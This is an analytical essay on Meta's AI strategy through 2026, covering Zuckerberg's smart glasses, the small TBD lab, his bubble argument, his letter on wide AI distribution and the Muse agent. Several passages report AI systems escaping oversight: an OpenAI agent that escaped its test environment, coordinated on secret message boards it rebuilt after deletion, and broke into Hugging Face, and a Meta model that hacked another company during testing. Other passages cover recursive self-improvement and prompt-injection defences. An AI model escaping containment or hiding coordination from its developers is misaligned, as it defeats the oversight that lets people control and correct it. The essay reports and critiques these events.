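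Zuckerberg had become more optimistic about how soon people would switch to smart glasses. In 2024 he expected the one to two billion people who wear glasses to take about a decade to switch. Now he asked Heath whether the "vast majority" of those glasses could be AI glasses in "five or seven years". Heath reported that sales of Meta's Ray-Bans had reached the single-digit millions, after at least doubling in a year. If Meta sold five million pairs in one year and doubled its sales in each of the next seven, it would sell 640 million in the last year. The forecast is therefore not impossible, but it requires growth from a very early stage to continue at the same rate until almost everyone has switched.

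The Display itself was not meant to do this. Meta reportedly made only a couple of hundred thousand pairs, and Bosworth described the intended buyers as "optimizers". It was still on sale at $799 in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg told Heath that Meta's profit would come from people using AI and other services over time, rather than from a large margin on the device. The glasses would therefore make money only if Meta had an AI that people wanted to use, and Zuckerberg had just replaced the organisation responsible for building it.

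### A small lab without deadlines

Heath visited the new lab, known inside Meta as TBD, before the interview. It was next to Zuckerberg's desk in an area that required a special badge, and a couple of dozen researchers were working there with Wang and Friedman. In extracts published by Sources, Zuckerberg told Heath that he had started the lab because Meta was not on course to be "at the frontier", meaning among the developers of the most capable models.

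Zuckerberg called building a model "a group science project" and wanted the smallest group of people who could "fit the whole thing in their heads at once". A model's data, design and training affect one another, so someone who understands all of them may notice a problem that separate teams would miss. He also wanted few layers of management, because people's technical skills begin to decay soon after they become managers. The small group also explains the extraordinary pay, because if only a few dozen people can take part, each matters much more than an ordinary employee.

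Meta also aimed to give each researcher more computing power than any other lab did. Zuckerberg believed that Meta was already "way higher" on this measure, but the extracts contain no figures. Having more chips per person lets researchers test more ideas without waiting, which probably also helps to recruit them. But a company can double the ratio just by halving its staff. The ratio is also a poor guide to how large a model the company can train, which depends on how much computing power it can put into one training run.

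Zuckerberg said he set the researchers no deadlines. In his view, they were competitive and knew how fast the field was moving, so telling them to finish in six or nine months would only push them toward a worse solution. LeCun's account of the old organisation gives this some support. He told the Financial Times that the product teams had passed over its researchers' new ideas in favour of safe and proven ones, and that a company that works this way falls behind.

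Even so, the lab was under time pressure. Zuckerberg wrote in his June memo that Meta would start research on models to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*. By January 2026 Meta was planning to release two new models in the first half of the year, and the lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out that April. Zuckerberg had probably given up fixed dates for each piece of work, but not an overall schedule.

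### The agent that changed Facebook's algorithm

Heath asked Zuckerberg what he meant by claiming, at the start of his July letter, that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Zuckerberg gave the example of a team that had used a version of Llama 4 to build an agent that could improve parts of the Facebook algorithm, the software that chooses what people see. He said the agent had made several changes to the code that "a mid-level engineer would get promoted for". He described this as AI building AI that makes the product better.

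The description is accurate, since Facebook's algorithm is a form of AI, but Llama 4 improved that algorithm without becoming more capable itself. In recursive self-improvement, an AI helps make a more capable AI, which can then develop the next one more quickly. A better system for recommending posts cannot write code or train a language model, so it cannot continue that process.

There is a weaker connection through revenue. Better recommendations keep people on Facebook longer, which brings in advertising money that Meta can spend on chips and researchers, though any profitable product helps its maker in this way. According to Axios, Zuckerberg told investors in July that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% that quarter. But he credited Meta's recommendation AI in general, and people still did most of the work on it. He told Heath that the agent's changes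 were "still a low percentage of the overall improvements" to Facebook and Instagram, though he expected the share to grow.

The example is some evidence that AI could begin to improve itself, since an agent that can improve one machine-learning system might learn to improve the code that trains language models. But Zuckerberg describes only the successes. Without knowing how many of Llama 4's proposed changes failed and how much engineers helped it, readers can't judge how close it was to improving itself in this way. His account gives little support to the letter, which goes from glimpses of self-improvement to superintelligence being in sight within three sentences.

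### The argument for spending too much

When Heath asked whether AI was a bubble, Zuckerberg said, "I think it's quite possible." He compared it to railways and the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com years, which companies had borrowed too much to build. Many went bankrupt when demand fell short for a couple of years or the economy weakened, but what they had built still proved very valuable, often more so than its promoters had expected. He thought AI might escape a collapse if the models and demand kept growing, but he would not count on it.

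He nevertheless thought Meta should build quickly. "Misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate", but he believed "the risk is higher on the other side". *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes his example of a company that builds its data centres on the assumption that superintelligence will take five years, when it is possible in three. That company would be "out of position" on what Zuckerberg expected to be the most important technology in history.

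The conclusion depends on how likely superintelligence is to come early and how much being late would cost Meta, and Zuckerberg gave a number for neither. If the chance is *p* and the cost is *L*, building fast is the better bet when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × $200 billion. Being late would therefore have to cost more than $200 billion if the chance is 50%, or more than $1.8 trillion if it is 10%. Someone who shares Zuckerberg's confidence will find the argument easy to accept, but it gives a sceptic no reason to think superintelligence is more likely to come early.

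His example also considers only whether superintelligence takes three years or five. If it takes fifteen, the comparison with railways is much less reassuring, because track and cable last for decades while AI chips are out of date within several years. Meta would have to buy most of its computing power again. The example also assumes that a company with enough data centres will be in a position to compete. Meta had expected to own the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but Llama 4 still fell short.

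Zuckerberg made a stronger case that Meta could survive a mistake. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money, which depended partly on economic conditions they could not control. Meta had an advertising business that earned more than $40 billion a quarter, according to Goldman. Dafinchi's *META (2025 – Q2)* gives its planned capital spending for 2025 as $66 billion to $72 billion, so $200 billion would be about three years' worth. He also noted that a crash is a "great opportunity to go buy more", because failed companies' assets become cheap. This partly weakens his own case, since a company that expects a crash could save money by waiting for it, and his only reason not to wait is his fear of being late.

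A larger figure, $600 billion, is often cited alongside this argument, but it measures something else. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*, recounts that at a White House dinner two weeks before the interview, Zuckerberg promised to invest at least that much in the United States through 2028. A microphone then caught him telling President Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Meta's finance chief later explained that the sum covered all of the company's American investment plans, including ordinary business operations.

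Meta could survive such a loss, but other people would bear much of it. Most of the money belongs to shareholders, who cannot outvote Zuckerberg if they disagree about the odds. Some of the risk could also pass to lenders and outside investors, since Goldman cites a report that Meta was seeking $29 billion from private capital firms for its data centres. Zuckerberg would lose money too, but he alone could decide to take the bet. Molla, in *Zuckerberg: AI might be a bubble*, quotes him on the risk to "a company like Meta", and the only downside of moving fast that he named in his comparison was wasted money. Seven weeks earlier he had written that superintelligence would bring new dangers. A company in a hurry has less time to deal with them.

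## August and September 2026: the case for wide distribution and the Muse agent

In July 2025 Zuckerberg warned of new safety concerns without saying what they were. He addressed them in *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word letter on Meta's website dated 10 August 2026, where he argued that powerful AI is safest when as many people as possible have it. A shorter version, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), had appeared in the Wall Street Journal two weeks earlier.

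The weekend before the letter came out, Zuckerberg called Heath through his Meta glasses from a boat. According to Heath's *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (2026), Zuckerberg was publishing it now because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to know his values before the models arrived. He also saw the letter partly as a recruiting pitch, like his 2024 AGI announcement, and wanted to challenge the Silicon Valley view that powerful models are so dangerous that a few companies must keep control of them. Heath thought the claim about stronger models was bullish, since most observers believed Meta was still trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

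### Three principles

The letter rests on three principles: societies prosper by giving individuals more power, people should use superintelligence mainly to invent things, and safety comes from a balance of power.

To support the claim about individuals, Zuckerberg cites outsiders such as the Wright brothers, who built an aeroplane while working out of a bicycle shop. He adds that people disagree about what makes a good life, so no AI or group of experts should decide for them what superintelligence works on.

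Zuckerberg expects invention to create more jobs than automation destroys, because computing power will always be limited. If an AI could be discovering a drug, using it to replace a clerk would be a waste. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is a good reason to think people will still have useful work, but it does not show that the work will pay well. Nobody will pay a clerk much more than it costs to have an AI do the same job, and elsewhere in the letter Zuckerberg says AI could become 100 times more efficient, which would push that limit down.

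Zuckerberg illustrates the balance of power with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. But this argument assumes that the lawyers are equally good. Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy a better lawyer. Courts also have judges and rules of evidence, but much of what superintelligent agents do to each other would happen without either.

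Zuckerberg also redefines alignment, which usually means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. He argues that no single AI could be good for everybody, so each agent should share its own user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people will not trust agents that work against them, so developers will have solved alignment once billions of people use and scrutinise these agents.

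That conclusion does not follow. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, yet Meta reached a major settlement over young people's safety in 2026. People can also be wrong about whether an agent is serving them, especially if it is much more intelligent than they are. And an agent that faithfully serves its user may harm other people.

### Outbuilding the race to self-improvement

Heath found the letter's discussion of recursive self-improvement its most novel part. Zuckerberg begins by arguing that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not devote a lot of computing power to this will fall behind the labs that do. But an AI that made itself 100 times more efficient could outmatch everyone else combined while using a small fraction of the world's chips. It would then be the single dominant superintelligence he wants to prevent.

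Zuckerberg wants Meta, its rivals and cloud companies to build so much capacity that they can use enough of it for self-improvement to remain competitive and still commit the "significant majority" to goals that people set. He doesn't propose that labs agree to stay out of the race. Heath called the proposal "less a plan to stop the race than a proposal to outbuild it". He had not heard another head of a leading lab treat the problem as a question of how to allocate capital.

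Zuckerberg's own figure shows that leaving most chips to people does not guarantee them most of the effective computing power. Suppose labs put 20% of their chips into self-improvement and leave 80% to people. If the AI on the 20% becomes 100 times more efficient and the rest does not, the self-improving part has 20 × 100 = 2,000 units of effective computing power against 80, or about 96% of the total. The plan therefore works only if labs quickly pass each improvement on to the systems people use. Zuckerberg observes that rivals copy innovations within months, which helps, but a lab in a close race has a reason to reserve its best discoveries for self-improvement.

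He writes that an AI improving itself is "by definition" advancing its own goals, but people could set it the goal of making training cheaper. If he expects such a system to choose its own goals, he needs more safeguards than he offers. He asks labs to watch it carefully and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour, but he doesn't say who would decide or whether anyone would have to stop.

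Outbuilding is also expensive. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), a Cheeky Pint podcast, Zuckerberg recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before he had seen the models the money was meant to support. He also recalled asking Alexandr Wang whether Wang was sure it would work.

The letter offers one new check on Meta itself. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. A committee of independent directors will approve Meta's safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Heath considered this meaningful, but pointed out that Zuckerberg's extra votes let him effectively choose who sits on the board. He thinks the test will be whether the committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is highest. The committee's powers, as the letter describes them, also apply only to releases,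 but a self-improving system could become dangerous inside the lab before anyone proposes releasing it.

### Is it dangerous to hold a model back?

Heath interviewed Zuckerberg again at Meta's headquarters on 4 September. He published the conversation in Sources as *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* on 8 September, the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse. Zuckerberg said some labs were training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous". He named no company, but Heath's next question mentioned Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*.

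The charge has some force against a lab that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build better ones, because outsiders cannot examine the model or compete with it, but much less against a lab that delays a release to make the model safer. In August OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its hacking ability, and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Meta also had a stronger model that it had not released when Zuckerberg made the accusation. All labs have stronger unreleased models for a time, so the danger depends on how long they wait to release them and what they do with them in the meantime.

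Zuckerberg proposed countering hacking by giving everyone an AI that can strengthen their own systems. 虎嗅网's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026) is an edited Chinese translation of the interview and includes his main example, a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its staff turned to open models for help because they could not get access to certain closed ones. Zuckerberg concluded that far more organisations need strong defences than the hundred or so most important ones.

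The example supports him on that point, but it is also evidence against him. The intruder was an OpenAI agent that had escaped a test environment meant to isolate it. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* describes how agents coordinated the escape on secret message boards and set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the letter came days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. CNN reported that this hack also happened during testing.

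Nobody in these cases had decided to attack anyone. Platformer's columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, when developers have not shown that they can control it. Giving the same system to more people would not give developers that control. Some of Meta's researchers may share the worry. In July, Dawn Song, the company's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 AI company employees who asked the US government to develop a way to slow the technology down.

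Even when people do control their AI, defence can be harder than attack. An attacker needs only one weakness, but a hospital has to find and repair all of them, often in old software that it cannot easily replace. Zuckerberg expects AI to make most of the world's code provably secure in the long run. Until then, he wants labs to give the government early versions of models that are still in training, so that it can repair critical systems first. This is sensible, but it implies that the order in which people get access matters, and that giving a powerful model to everyone at once could be dangerous.

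Biological weapons are a harder case for Zuckerberg because no software update can protect people from a new virus. He calls for humility, since there are few precedents, and suggests controlling the physical materials and speeding up the approval of treatments. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". Platformer replies that he never explains how adjusting later would work for a disaster that cannot be corrected afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic.

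Critics also noted that the letter serves Meta's interests. It defends distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, and Platformer points out that this would let Meta learn from its rivals' best models. PPC Land, a site about the advertising business, found that the phrase "balance of power" appears 23 times in the letter but the word "advertising" never does, though advertising pays for nearly everything Meta builds. Meta's commercial motive doesn't refute Zuckerberg's argument, just as his rivals' commercial motives didn't refute theirs in 2024.

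### Using a model and having one

In 2024 Zuckerberg wanted to counter concentrated power by publishing model weights. By September 2026 he thought getting AI into ordinary people's hands was more important, and he told Heath, "It's not that everything we do is open source either." Muse gives them much of the benefit of a strong model, but it is a service that Meta can withdraw, unlike downloaded weights.

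Meta offers its new models in both ways:

| Model | Date | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Through Meta; weights not published |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights; small enough for one consumer graphics card |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Weights published 15 October 2026 | Download, or through companies that host it |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Through Meta's developer service and its coding tool |

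Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first of these models as a step toward personal superintelligence, but nobody outside the company could then run it independently. Meta returned to open weights with Glimmer, though it is a small model, at 30 billion parameters. The letter promised more open-weight releases, and in August Meta said it would release the weights of Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

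They took about nine weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release, and the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model was Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 4 Maverick, so Zuckerberg did not apply the exception for very large models that he had described to investors in 2025. Meta gave it extra safety training because its weights would be public. The licence restricts commercial use, though many developers can use the model for free.

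The model can run at home on two Mac Studios, Apple's desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Zuckerberg had told Heath a month earlier that billions of people were not going to "buy a Mac Studio and configure it". Most people will therefore use the open model through a hosting company, but they can switch hosts if they dislike the terms, which still limits Meta's power.

Three days before publishing these weights, Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, through its own services. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool, could use the most powerful version.

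The balance of power that Zuckerberg describes also needs agents that differ from one another, and he writes that it would help if several labs' models had different values. Millions of Muse agents may serve different people, but they run on the same few models. A flaw in one of those models, or a decision by Meta, could affect all the agents at once. Zuckerberg told Heath that perhaps no more than a dozen companies could build the best personal agents. If he is right, billions of people will depend on those companies for their power.

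### What went wrong with Llama 4

Zuckerberg told Heath that when Meta launched Llama 4, "I think we were off the trajectory that we needed to be on". He had wrongly assumed that building larger language models would be like Meta's other work in machine learning. In another interview later that month, which 龙 covered in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he said he had organised the Llama team like the ones behind Instagram's recommendations and advertising, with hundreds of people or more working in parallel. He called the period after Llama 4 his scariest moment, because he had believed Meta was on track.

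Engineers can work on a recommendation system in parallel, testing many small changes on users separately and keeping the ones that help. But a language model comes out of one enormous training run, which is why Zuckerberg built a small lab around his desk in 2025.

Someone at Meta gave Big Technology a more technical explanation, saying the company had stopped the exploratory research that other labs continued, so it was behind on reasoning and on mixture-of-experts designs like Maverick's. The two accounts are compatible, since a large organisation with product deadlines has little room for exploration. Neither covers LeCun's allegation that the team had fudged its benchmark results.

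Zuckerberg said the next large model, code-named Watermelon, would ship soon and was "a significantly more advanced pre-train", referring to the first and largest stage of training. When Heath asked whether it would reach the frontier, Zuckerberg would not commit. Five weeks later Meta released Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes it as a frontier model and the next step on the company's "scaling ladder". Wonder is probably Watermelon, judging by the timing and the description.

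### The Muse agent

In 2024 Zuckerberg imagined hundreds of millions of agents with their own accounts, serving businesses and creators. The Muse agent is closer to the personal superintelligence described in his 2025 letter. Each user gets a virtual machine, a computer simulated in Meta's data centres, on which Muse can open websites, log in to services and write software. The user gives Muse a long-term goal, and it keeps working on the goal after they close the app. At night it saves notes on the day's work to its memory. It can also suggest new projects, which Zuckerberg thinks will help people who don't know what to ask an AI to do.

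Zuckerberg used his own Muse agent to plan a baking project each weekend for his three-year-old daughter and order the ingredients. He then told it which steps were too hard so it could choose better next time. It also watched for climbing permits for an older daughter and criticised videos of his martial arts training.

An agent with this much access can do a lot of damage. It might follow instructions that somebody has hidden in a web page (prompt injection) and send out its user's private information. Meta therefore keeps passwords and card numbers in a separate store that the main agent cannot read. "Sentinel" agents check what goes in and out of the virtual machine, and Muse has to ask its user before it logs in, pays or passes on sensitive information. At first, it can only read a user's email and needs further permission to send any.

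These rules cannot cover every case, so Zuckerberg also wants the model to have some discretion. His example, in 新浪网's *扎克伯格最新访谈* (2026), is an agent that knows its user is pregnant but does not mention it to the restaurant when booking a table. He said Meta designs for this discretion from the start of training because it is hard to add to a finished model.

Muse launched with up to 100 million free tokens a week, and a paid subscription for people who need more. Zuckerberg expects Muse to pay for itself by helping users earn and save money, with Meta eventually taking "a very small cut" of transactions, possibly from the seller. This would keep the agent free for most people, as his argument about distribution requires, but it would also give Meta a financial interest in what Muse buys. If sellers can pay different rates, Meta earns more when Muse chooses the ones that pay most. Even with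 a single rate, it earns more when users spend more. These incentives could conflict with the letter's definition of alignment as helping people achieve "their goals, not ours".

Muse reached the top of the American app charts within two weeks, and people had downloaded it more than 2.5 million times by 22 September, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by 虎嗅网.

### What Meta can see, and what the glasses can

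People will get the most from Muse if they connect their email, messages and health records to it, so Meta has to persuade them that this is safe. Zuckerberg told Heath that he and Nat Friedman had recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, to build a confidential virtual machine for Muse. The aim was to ensure that "even Meta cannot see the content that is in there" and to let outsiders verify this.

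He compared the idea to WhatsApp, where encryption prevents Meta from reading messages. Messages are harder to protect in Muse, because WhatsApp's servers only pass on encrypted text, while an agent must read a message to act on it. The usual solution is a processor that encrypts a program's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and produces a signed record of the software it is running. Users then have to trust the chip and the published software, but don't have to rely on the company to behave well.

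The confidential machine was not ready for general use when Muse launched. Zuckerberg said Meta would publish the details in the coming weeks, and The Next Web pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the claim until it did. It is unclear whether Meta had published them by December 2026. Meta did release the Spark 1.2 weights, though later than "the coming weeks" suggested, which is mildly encouraging.

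Heath also pressed Zuckerberg about Meta's smart glasses, which cinemas, schools and other places had begun to ban. The glasses have a light that comes on when the camera is recording. 404 Media had reported on a $60 modification that disables it, and some wearers were filming strangers without their consent. Zuckerberg defended the light and said if someone tampers with it, "we should basically brick the camera". He admitted that Meta had "let up" on explaining its safeguards as the glasses became more popular.

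Fortune (2026) reported in July that an update to Meta's glasses would turn off the camera if the wearer had damaged or destroyed the light. The glasses already did this when something covered the light. By September, Meta had disabled the cameras of thousands of users. *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) gives the company's estimate that people had tampered with fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses sold. The estimate can include only tampering that Meta can detect.

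The dispute remains even when the light works, because people have to notice it and know what it means, and by then the wearer may already have filmed them. Meta rejected a shutter sound as impractical because it would have to be loud enough for people nearby to hear. Zuckerberg has since said that Muse will come to all of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, so their cameras will supply information to an agent that remembers what it learns. The confidential machine would keep those memories from Meta, but it would not protect the people the wearer had recorded.
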